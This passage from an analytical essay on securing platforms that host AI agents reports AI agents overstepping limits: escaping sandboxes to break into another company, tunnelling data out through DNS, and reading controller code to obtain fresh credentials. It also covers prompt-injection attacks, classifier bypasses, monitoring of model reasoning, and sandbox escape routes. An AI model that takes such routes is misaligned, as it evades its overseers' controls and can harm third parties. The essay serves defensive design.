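AWS's AgentCore exposes credentials in a similar way. Any code in the microVM can obtain the credentials of the agent's execution role, whatever network setting the operator chooses, according to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. If a malicious PDF took over the invoice agent, the attacker would have every AWS permission the firm had given the agent. AWS advises operators to give an agent no more permissions than the people who can call it have. Otherwise a caller could use the agent to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves, as Tymshare's customer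 did with the compiler.

AgentCore's command-line tool generates broad permissions, which AWS tells customers not to use in production. In April 2026, Unit 42 showed that the default role from AgentCore's starter toolkit let one agent read the stored memories of every other agent in the same account. If the invoice firm also ran a payroll agent, a hijacked invoice agent could read what the payroll agent remembered. The exposure is wider when several agents share a machine under the *Instances* option. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that any code on the machine can read the credentials of every agent there.

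Generous default permissions make a first deployment easy, but operators may never notice that an agent has permissions it doesn't need. A platform that started each agent with no permissions would cause more failed deployments and support calls, though operators would notice a missing permission the first time their agent needed it.

### Deciding where traffic can go

Egress is traffic that leaves the agent's environment, and a platform can require all of it to pass through a program on the host. *Tracekit Box* describes such a program in detail. When an agent asks to connect to an address on the operator's list, the program goes through these steps:

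1. It looks up the numerical address for the requested name and refuses private and internal addresses, including the one that hands out cloud credentials.
2. It asks a separate program, the signer, to decide on the connection and record the decision.
3. It connects to the exact address it checked, so nobody can redirect the name to another machine in between.
4. For an encrypted web connection, it checks that the server name in the agent's opening message matches the name the agent requested.

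If the name is not on the list and the signer allows the request, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it. Tracekit Box looks up the name only after approval, because a lookup can leak data. DNS, the system that turns names into numerical addresses, sends each lookup to the servers responsible for that name. An agent could encode a password in a made-up name under an attacker's domain, and the attacker's server would receive it even if the agent never connected.

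In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the network filter did not cover. Red Hat (2026) found a similar gap while testing its own controls. Its rules blocked ordinary connections but allowed lookups through any DNS server, and the tester got a file out by encoding it in lookups. Red Hat then restricted lookups to its cluster's own DNS service, which stops the agent from contacting outside DNS servers directly. Some data could still leave inside the names being looked up if that service forwards names it doesn't recognize to the internet.

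Filtering destinations also does not control what an approved destination receives. On most encrypted connections, Tracekit Box can read only the host, the port and the server name. Some approved services fetch material for their callers and can pass data on. CoSAI describes a test in which models used the web search built into a model provider's API to reach sites that their network filter blocked. The invoice agent does not need web search, so its proxy should reject any model request that includes it.

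Despite these gaps, egress rules can stop attacks that a model doesn't recognize. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's security researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that the model had no reason to find the instruction suspicious because it came from the user. Blocking connections to unknown addresses would have prevented the transfer, as would keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

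### Keys the agent never holds

An agent can use a key without having it. Airlock's supervisor adds the payment key outside the agent's machine, and Tracekit Box does something similar with placeholders. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. The firm gives its payment key to the proxy on the host and specifies the one address where the proxy may use it.
2. The agent receives a placeholder, a random string that the payment service would reject.
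3. The agent's code sends a payment request with the placeholder where the key would normally go.
4. The proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request.
5. If the reply contains the key, the proxy removes it before the agent receives the reply.

The agent's code does not have to change, because it uses the placeholder like an ordinary key. But the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to replace the placeholder with the real key, so it can read every payment and becomes part of the trusted computing base.

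Microsoft's version is stricter because each placeholder works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. Microsoft adopted this design after an early test in which an agent's access to GitHub expired. The agent read the source code of the program that controlled it, worked out the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials for later. It did this to finish its task, with no attacker involved, and the code it needed was on the same machine.

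Microsoft's documentation is less clear about whether tool code receives tokens. It describes a separate service that issues a short-lived token to each tool process, but also states that tool code never handles tokens directly. The token issued to the process may be a placeholder.

A proxy prevents theft of a key but not its misuse. An attacker who controls the invoice agent can still send payments through the proxy until the session ends, but cannot copy the key and use it later from another machine, where the firm's limits may not apply.

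Secrets can also reach an agent inside ordinary data. Microsoft's agent once found a customer's credential in a code repository, quoted it in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them. The filter can remove only the secrets it detects, so it will probably miss some, as scanners do.

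### Red Hat's test

Red Hat reports that isolating an agent's tools cut credential theft from 67% to zero. The tester tried 15 kinds of attack, in six categories, on the OpenClaw assistant, using 91 prompts at each of three levels of protection. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had refused every attack prompt, which would have left the other controls untested, so the tester used a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 altered to stop refusing requests.

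At the first level, the agent's tools ran in the same container as its main program, which also held 22 sensitive settings such as keys and tokens. At the second level, the tools ran in a separate container with none of these settings, and a network rule blocked all traffic except DNS. The third level added a classifier that screened prompts for injected instructions.

| Attack | No controls | Separate container and network rule | With classifier |
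|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50% to 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking control of the cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Misusing permitted tools | 17% to 40% | 20% to 38% | 17% to 50% |
| Planting text in memory or settings | 25% to 67% | 17% to 25% | 33% to 50% |

The 67% figure applies to two of the three credential attacks, and the third succeeded half the time. The 91 prompts covered 15 kinds of attack, an average of about six each, so small differences between the columns mean little, and the classifier probably did not make memory attacks easier.

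The drop to zero is still convincing because moving the tools away from the keys explains it. The second container held no keys in its settings, and file permissions protected the one token that remained. Stronger isolation did not cause the improvement, since this was an ordinary container with elevated privileges, not a microVM.

Red Hat kept the keys in the same environment as the agent's main program. This is reasonable if an attacker can only send prompts, but a platform that runs operators' code cannot trust the main program either, so it has to keep the keys outside the whole agent.

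In the other rows, attacks that misused permitted tools succeeded about as often with the controls as without them. So did some attacks on memory, because an agent that keeps notes has to be able to write them.

### An identity for each agent, and a gateway for its tools

A platform also has to know which agent is making a request. Red Hat gives each agent a short-lived cryptographic identity based on the open standard SPIFFE. The platform supplies the identity when the agent starts and replaces it when it expires. Because each agent has its own identity, an operator can cut off an invoice agent without disturbing a payroll agent, and a log can record which agent made a call.

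Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential is useful. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. CoSAI attributes part of the damage to a database password that never changed and a network key that anyone could reuse. Microsoft's agent uses identity tokens that last about an hour. A thief can still submit many payments in that time, so short-lived credentials need other limits too.

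The agent sends every tool call to a tool gateway, which reads the permissions attached to the agent's identity and rejects any call they don't cover. Red Hat's gateway ignores the prompt and the model's reasoning. If hidden text causes the invoice agent to call a tool for deleting suppliers, the gateway rejects the call because the agent lacks that permission. The gateway also obtains separate credentials for the service behind each tool, so the agent never handles them.

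Red Hat acknowledges that customers have to configure this. By default, its tool servers use the developer's own credentials, which are often broader than an agent needs. An agent can also misuse a tool it is allowed to use. In Red Hat's story of the $4,000 charge, the agent gave a permitted billing tool the wrong account number. A gateway that checked only the tool's name would have approved the call, so the billing service would also have needed to check which accounts the agent could charge.

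The gym's booking system also lacked this kind of check. CoSAI therefore recommends that permissions specify whose resources an agent may act on and up to what limit, and that the platform check both on every call. For the invoice agent, "may submit payments" would become "may pay each supplier on file up to $5,000 per day from this client's account".

Gateways also have gaps. Microsoft found that its agent could perform an action blocked in one tool by using another channel that skipped the check, and that a tool server could expand what it offered after approval without anyone noticing. Microsoft has fixed both problems, but each new tool may introduce another gap, so someone has to look for other ways to carry out blocked actions.

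### Limits on amounts and rates

A spending limit does not depend on anyone detecting the attack. If the gateway allows at most *C* dollars a day in total and somebody notices the theft on the *d*-th day, then

$$\text{loss} \le C \times d.$$

With a daily limit of $20,000, a theft that starts on Friday and that the firm discovers on Monday can cost at most $80,000. The firm can reduce this maximum by lowering the limit or checking the account over the weekend. A limit that is too low blocks legitimate payments, and the firm might need a higher one at the end of each month.

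The gateway has to count spending across sessions. If each session had its own limit, a thief could upload ten invoices in ten sessions and spend ten times as much. The count also has to include retries. A gateway that records invoice numbers can reject a second payment for the same invoice, which an agent might send if it restarts partway through a payment.

Rate limits work the same way for actions that cost no money. In the same story from Red Hat, an agent opened 43 duplicate support tickets overnight. A limit of five would have prevented 38 of them. CoSAI also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when its behavior becomes unusual. For the invoice agent, the trigger might be three refused payments in ten minutes. A bug in a non-malicious agent would trip it too, and the firm would probably want to know about the bug.

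For larger payments, the firm can require a second approval. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to a safe-deposit box that needs two keys, so that no single mistake or deception is enough to open it. For example, a client might have to approve any payment over $2,000 through an app that the agent cannot reach. But people stop reading requests when there are too many. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention the more they saw. A client who has to approve every $40 stationery bill may also approve a fraudulent one.

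### Records the agent cannot alter

If the invoice firm and a client disagree about a payment, they need a record of what the agent did. A log kept inside the agent's environment is weak evidence, because whoever controls the agent may be able to edit the log. AWS warns that an agent running with elevated privileges under the *Instances* option can stop the programs that collect its logs. AWS can still shut the machine down, but the log may be incomplete.

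Tracekit Box keeps its records outside the agent's environment. A signer that the agent cannot reach signs each record, and each record depends on the one before it, forming a chain. Anyone can check the chain later without contacting the platform, and the check fails if a record has been changed. If Tracekit Box cannot save an important record, such as the use of a key, it stops the job. A demonstration run produced 102 records, 46 of which were decisions about what to allow.

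The signature proves that nobody changed a record after the signer signed it, but not that the record was true. In the published runs, the signer ran under the same host account as the rest of Tracekit Box, so another program under that account could have forged records. A witness on a separate machine can expose later changes to the log. If the platform runs the signer, a client who does not trust the platform would want someone else to run the witness.

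Tracekit Box also records only what crosses the boundary. Its log can show that the invoice agent contacted the payment service at 10:05 and used the firm's key, but not why the model chose that supplier.

A platform can find security incidents sooner if someone reviews its records. Anthropic discovered incidents from its own model evaluations only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to review 141,006 past runs, and the affected organizations had not noticed them either. CoSAI recommends sending an alert whenever the platform refuses a request. Repeated attempts to reach a blocked address may mean that an attacker has taken over the agent and is looking for an address that isn't blocked.

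### What the invoice agent may do

The table gives one possible set of grants for the invoice agent, assuming that the platform enforces each limit from outside.

| Grant | Narrowest useful form | Worst outcome it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded invoices | Read only the current client's | The agent sends them to any destination it may write to |
| Supplier database | Look up one supplier at a time, with no changes | The agent copies the supplier list entry by entry |
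| Model provider | One function at one address, with a key the proxy adds | The provider receives everything the agent reads, and the bill reaches its limit |
| Payment service | Pay suppliers on file from this client's account, up to $5,000 each and $20,000 in total per day | $20,000 a day goes to the wrong suppliers |
| Memory | Write notes about this client only | A false note misdirects the client's later payments |

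Some of the worst outcomes require a combination of grants. Reading invoices is harmless if the agent cannot send anything out, and contacting the model provider reveals little if the agent has read nothing confidential. The invoice agent needs both grants, so the firm has to trust the provider with its clients' invoices.

The restriction to suppliers on file is only as good as the firm's procedure for adding suppliers. A fraudster who gets onto the list by sending a few genuine-looking invoices becomes a permitted recipient. The agent should therefore have no way to add suppliers, even if a person then has to type in each new one.

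The firm writes most of these rules, and if it is a front for thieves, it will make them permissive. The platform can still set its own upper limits, for example on how many outside addresses a new operator's agents may contact.

### A permitted payment to the wrong supplier

Suppose the database lists two suppliers, Hartley Paper and Hartley Print. An invoice for $1,840 arrives from Hartley Paper, and the model chooses Hartley Print. The agent submits the payment with its own identity, through the approved gateway, from the right client's account. Hartley Print is on file, and the amount is below both the daily limit and the $2,000 threshold for client approval. The proxy adds the key, the payment goes through, and the signer records it correctly.

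Any access rule that blocked this payment would also have blocked a correct one, because the client buys from both suppliers and might owe Hartley Print $1,840 next week. The payment is wrong because it doesn't match the invoice, which the gateway has not read. A second model could compare the two, but it might confuse the same supplier names or follow the same hidden text. If the client records its orders in advance, the gateway could check each payment against an open order. This would catch many mistakes, but plenty of small firms buy paper without creating an order first.

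Microsoft encountered the same problem, which it summarizes as "Right authority, wrong action," with an agent that was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one in which that had been safe.

Microsoft now requires a person to approve every change its agent makes. It is building a guard, separate from the agent, that would let low-risk changes through without that approval, based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. For the Hartley payment, the guard might check whether the tax number on the invoice matches the one on file. It would stop this payment if it read the number correctly, but it would rely on judgment and would sometimes be wrong. Microsoft describes the guard as the least settled part of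 its design.

The firm could also hold each payment for a day and send the client a list of the payments due. A client who remembers ordering paper, not printing, would quickly spot the mistake. If the client misses it, the firm will have to ask Hartley Print for the money back.

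## The argument for containment over inspection, and its objections

A scanner would have found nothing wrong with the invoice agent's code, and a microVM would have let the payment to Hartley Print through. Neither method stops every harmful act, so a platform has to decide which one to depend on most. The case for depending on containment has five premises:

1. The platform cannot reliably tell harmful agents from harmless ones by examining their code.
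2. A boundary applies to every agent alike, whatever its code does.
3. One boundary that the platform controls is easier to check than thousands of agents that keep changing.
4. A harmful agent does less damage inside a boundary than outside one.
5. The usefulness that agents lose inside the boundary is an acceptable price.

If all five are true, a platform should spend its money and staff time on the boundary first and treat inspection as a supplement.

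Anthropic reasons similarly about its own products, dividing an agent's risk into how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. A hard limit on what the agent can reach caps the damage without anyone having to predict what the agent will do.

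### Judging an agent by its code

Premise 1 has the best support. No reviewer can judge every program correctly, and scanners that catch most attacks also flag many harmless skills. In addition, the invoice that misdirects a payment may not exist yet when the reviewer reads the code.

The premise is weaker for careless operators, who aren't hiding their mistakes, and for agents that come with machine-checked proofs. However, few operators could supply one today.

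AI reviewers will probably get better at spotting malicious code, but malicious operators can use the same models to disguise it. They can also run a public scanner on their agent as often as they like before uploading it.

### Whether the boundary holds

The same hypervisor confines a thief's agent, a careless firm's agent and an honest agent hijacked by instructions in a PDF. This is the advantage that premise 2 describes, but it also means that every malicious agent on the platform can exploit a hypervisor flaw that lets agents out, whereas a scanner that misses a malicious agent lets in only that one.

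*The Sandboxing Manifesto* states in premise 3 that, with a sandbox, a platform must decide whether to trust a specification rather than whether to trust the agent. A tester can try to break a specification such as "no connections except to these four addresses", and the result doesn't depend on which agent the platform runs next.

Someone still has to test that the containment works. In some of Anthropic's security evaluations in 2026, Claude broke into real organizations' systems from a test environment that should have had no internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner (quoted in Willison, 2026). Trying a single internet connection from inside the environment would probably have revealed the mistake.

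Anthropic's experience with three products over two years is evidence for premise 3. The standard components (hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters) proved dependable, but the software Anthropic built around them had flaws. Anthropic wrote the network proxy that let files out of Cowork. It also wrote the code behind three flaws in Claude Code, its coding agent, which acted on files in a project folder before asking the user whether to trust that folder. Anthropic therefore advises other developers to be wary of custom components.

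Modal, a cloud company whose sandboxes a runaway agent used in July, gives a similar account. Its technology chief said that a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's isolation had not failed. Both companies are describing their own products, and "dependable" can only mean that nobody has reported a failure.

The evidence against premises 2 and 3 comes mainly from OpenAI. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into another company's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents escaped again in September despite security upgrades.

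Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents (Sabin, 2026, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*). In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes of ordinary virtual machines, "It won't work," and quotes a tester who had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, try to escape from one. The model succeeded often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to attack; even a simulated display adds to the risk.

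The cryptographer Matthew Green raises a doubt that a better hypervisor would not resolve. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), he points out that agents in separate sandboxes have influenced one another by leaving instructions where others would read them. Personal agents that read email and shared documents could spread harmful instructions in the same way, much as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. Green notes that nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild. If the invoice agent emailed suppliers whose own agents read the messages, the instructions could spread even if every sandbox worked perfectly. The firm could reduce this risk by letting the agent fill in only the amount and date of a fixed message.

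### Why the experiences differ

Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiences conflict less than they seem to. In Anthropic's products, Claude usually works on what its user asked for, so it has little reason to attack the boundary, although Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. It later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

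A platform that accepts strangers' agents should prepare for conditions closer to OpenAI's. The operator chooses the model and may instruct it to escape. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon be as capable as those that escaped.

Some security engineers blame the sandbox more than the models. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI had not designed its environment for hostile code. Browser makers, by contrast, assume that attackers will eventually break their sandboxes and add other barriers to limit the damage. Thomas Ptacek, another security researcher, thinks even an open-weight model from 2025 could have escaped with suitable tools.

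If they are right, the incident is evidence about one poorly designed boundary. But OpenAI has since strengthened its defenses and used its strongest models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the results included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is better for OpenAI's own testers to find these flaws than for an attacker to, but the number of flaws suggests that a platform should expect its boundary to fail occasionally.

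### Making escapes harder

A platform can expose less code to the agent, as Firecracker does by leaving out most simulated devices. A passage quoted in the comments on Schneier's post describes the same kind of test against Firecracker. The agent froze the machine by exploiting Linux kernel flaws that newer versions had already fixed, but it did not escape. The tester thought it might have escaped with more time. On a shared server, a freeze could stop other customers' agents, so containment only partly succeeded.

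The type of boundary is a poor guide to how much it exposes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked 14 features that past attackers had used to take over a kernel or escape from a container. Code could reach 5 of them from inside gVisor, 7 from inside the Firecracker microVM product, 11 from inside the container product, and 12 from inside another microVM product. An attacker who can reach a feature cannot necessarily exploit it, but a platform would need to know these numbers before choosing a product.

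Hardware can also isolate the software that enforces the rules from both the agent and the host, as Airlock does. But Abdollahi and colleagues have so far built Airlock only for Arm's design, and versions for AMD and Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation.

Fast patching depends largely on the platform. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of isolation software usually had a fix ready on the day they disclosed a flaw. The products built on that software took from 0 to more than 471 days to adopt newer versions. One product's default version for self-hosting customers had not changed for 399 days. A platform running such an old version could be exposed to publicly known flaws.

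Andronchik and Lokhmakov also warn against relying too much on a lack of published flaws. One product's isolation software had none, but its developers did not routinely test it with random inputs, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it, so they treat its safety as unmeasured.

Premises 2 and 3 still hold, but in a weaker form. A boundary restricts every agent alike only until someone finds a way through it, and although it is easier to check than thousands of agents, it must be checked continually. The escapes do not make inspection better than containment, because a model that can find unknown flaws in a hypervisor can probably also write code that passes a scanner.

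### How much damage a contained agent can do

Premise 4 is true of an agent that attacks other customers or the platform, but less clearly true of one that misuses permissions the operator gave it, as in the attack on Cowork and the payment to Hartley Print.

How much loss the boundary prevents therefore depends on where the valuable things are. If the most valuable thing an agent could steal belongs to another customer, containment prevents most of the possible loss. If it is the operator's own bank account, which the agent needs to use, the spending limit provides most of the protection.

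Containment can also make a failure harder to notice. Large companies install software on their computers to detect intruders. When some of them considered using Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor what Claude was doing. Claude ran inside a virtual machine, and the software could detect that the machine was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

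An agent platform has the same problem on a larger scale, and encrypted virtual machines make it worse. Slow detection is expensive even with a daily payment limit, because losses can continue each day, up to the limit. The platform can recover some visibility by recording what crosses the boundary. However, *Tracekit Box* reports that, as far as its developers know, none of the agent sandboxes they reviewed produces a record of its decisions that an outsider can verify.

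### What agents lose inside the boundary

Containment only slightly slows agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model. Losing functions is a bigger problem. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork's agent inside a virtual machine, and whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside so that Claude could still talk to the user and help fix the problem. It also moved out the local tool servers, partly because some of them had to work with other programs on the user's computer.

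Anthropic judged that moving the agent loop, which it had written itself, out of the virtual machine made little difference to security, since the code Claude runs stays inside. A platform did not write the invoice agent's loop, so it has to keep that loop inside the virtual machine and accept that the agent can't run if the machine fails.

Prasakis writes that most users of coding agents, who can choose whether to use a sandbox, seem to go without one, though the evidence is anecdotal. A platform can require containment, but operators who find the rules too strict can move to a competitor with looser ones.

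Stronger containment has also been expensive for OpenAI, which paused training twice. In August it reported significant costs and delays to its research, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Containment can also make an agent more useful. Anthropic's sandbox let Claude Code do more without asking, which cut permission requests by 84%. Anthropic also observes that people can deploy an agent far more widely if it can only read a database.

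Premise 5 is therefore reasonable for the invoice agent, which needs only a few addresses and one kind of payment. It is harder to defend for an agent that researches companies across the open web, because a short list of approved addresses would make it nearly useless. A platform could let that agent read any site and withhold confidential data from it, but this would still rule out some useful work.

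### Checking actions as they happen

A platform could also inspect an agent's actions instead of its code. This avoids part of the problem in premise 1, because the reviewer sees the actual payment, with its amount and recipient, rather than having to predict it.

Claude Code originally asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, but most were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. Better evidence of carelessness is that users paid less attention as requests accumulated, because a harmful request after fifty harmless ones is likely to get only a glance. Experienced users approved requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have watched the overall direction of the work rather than each step.

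A model can check every action without getting tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides which commands may run. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts would succeed is

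$$1-0.83^n,$$

which is 61% for five attempts and 84% for ten. Real attempts are not independent, and a platform could suspend an agent after its first blocked action. But an attacker who learns what the classifier misses can do much better than 17%. Willison describes an attack by Johann Rehberger that, by Rehberger's account, worked about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, and auto mode blocked the command that would have done so.

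An attack on the model is also more likely to succeed if the attacker can keep trying. On one benchmark for prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Anthropic treats auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

Monitoring is still worth having. OpenAI ran its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on records of the July incident. The monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into the other company. OpenAI had improved these monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the warning signs in late May, but the people who handled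 the first security incident in July did not realize how significant those signs were. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

An agent platform often cannot read the model's reasoning, because it passes between the operator's code and an outside provider. The platform can still inspect actions live as they cross its boundary, but this works only if containment leaves the agent no way around the check.

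### Comparing the expected losses

Some rough arithmetic shows which premises matter most. Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 agents, and *h* of them turn out to be malicious in a given year. Let *r* be the scanner's recall, *q* the chance that a malicious agent gets through the boundary, *U* the average loss from a malicious agent with no boundary or outside it, and *K* the average loss from one that stays inside. The expected losses for the year are

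$$\begin{aligned}
\text{scanning alone:}\quad & h(1-r)U\\
\text{containment alone:}\quad & h\,[qU+(1-q)K]\\
\text{both:}\quad & h(1-r)\,[qU+(1-q)K].
\end{aligned}$$

These values are invented for illustration. There are 20 malicious agents, the scanner catches 85% of them, and 1% of malicious agents can get through the boundary. The average loss is $1,000,000 without containment. With containment it is $20,000, which is the most the invoice agent's limit lets it pay in one day. The scanner also flags 15% of the harmless agents, or about 1,500, and a person correctly clears each false alarm at a cost of $100. The boundary costs $500,000 a year in machines, support and lost business.

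| | Expected losses | Running costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning alone | $3,000,000 | $150,000 | $3,150,000 |
| Containment alone | $596,000 | $500,000 | $1,096,000 |
| Both | $89,400 | $650,000 | $739,400 |

With these values, containment alone costs about a third as much as scanning alone, and using both is cheapest. Changing any one of four assumptions far enough would make scanning alone cheaper than containment alone.

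| Assumption | Value used | Scanning alone is cheaper if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting through the boundary | 1% | Above about 11.5% |
| Loss from a contained malicious agent | $20,000 | Above about $124,000 |
| Scanner's recall | 85% | Above about 95% |
| Yearly cost of the boundary | $500,000 | Above about $2,550,000 |

A boundary that failed against more than one in nine malicious agents would be very bad by today's standards, but nobody has good figures on how often boundaries fail against attackers with the newest models. The limit on contained losses is easier to reach. A theft of $20,000 a day that went unnoticed for a week would cost $140,000, so slow detection could reverse the ranking even if no agent ever escaped.

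Sentry's scanner has also reached the recall needed, at least on a benchmark. It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and flagged 23.4% of the benign ones. At those rates, scanning alone would cost about $554,000, roughly half as much as containment alone. But the attackers in that test had not adapted their skills to get past Sentry's scanner. If operators tested their uploads against the scanner and this cut its recall to 50%, the expected losses from scanning alone would be $10 million.

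The calculation also leaves out honest agents that someone hijacks after admission, which a code scan cannot catch. If a hijacked agent does as much damage as a malicious one, each hijacking adds $1,000,000 to the cost of scanning alone and $29,800 to the cost of containment alone. One hijacking a year would make containment cheaper again, even with Sentry's figures.

The total for using both assumes that agents that pass the scanner are no better at escaping than the rest. But an operator skilled enough to get an agent past the scanner may well be able to write one that escapes. OpenAI draws a related lesson in its technical report on the July incident, that security controls have to be independent of one another. If the three agents that pass the scanner account for the whole risk of escape, using both would cost about $906,000, which is still less than containment alone.

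Scanning is worth adding only if there are enough malicious agents to catch. With five a year instead of 20, the scanner would prevent about $127,000 in losses but cost $150,000 to run. A platform in that position might do better with a scanner that catches fewer attacks and raises far fewer false alarms.

### What inspection and provenance still add

Each malicious agent that a scanner removes is one fewer that can look for a flaw in the containment boundary, and exploiting a single flaw could affect every customer.

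Inspection can also help the platform decide what access to grant. If a reviewer finds that the invoice agent contacts only a database, a model provider and a payment service, the platform can limit it to those three. If the reviewer has missed a hidden connection to a fourth address, the boundary will block it, and the refusal will alert the platform. The mistake then does much less harm than it would if the platform had relied on review alone.

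Provenance is most useful after something goes wrong, because it can show which other agents contain the same malicious library as the bad agent and who supplied them. A boundary can block the bad agent but does not provide this information.

A platform can also inspect the boundary itself. It has the source code for its own network proxy and payment gateway, can freeze their versions, and doesn't have to worry that their authors are trying to fool the reviewer. Since Anthropic's failures were in this kind of software, an hour reviewing the proxy probably protects more customers than an hour reviewing one operator's agent.
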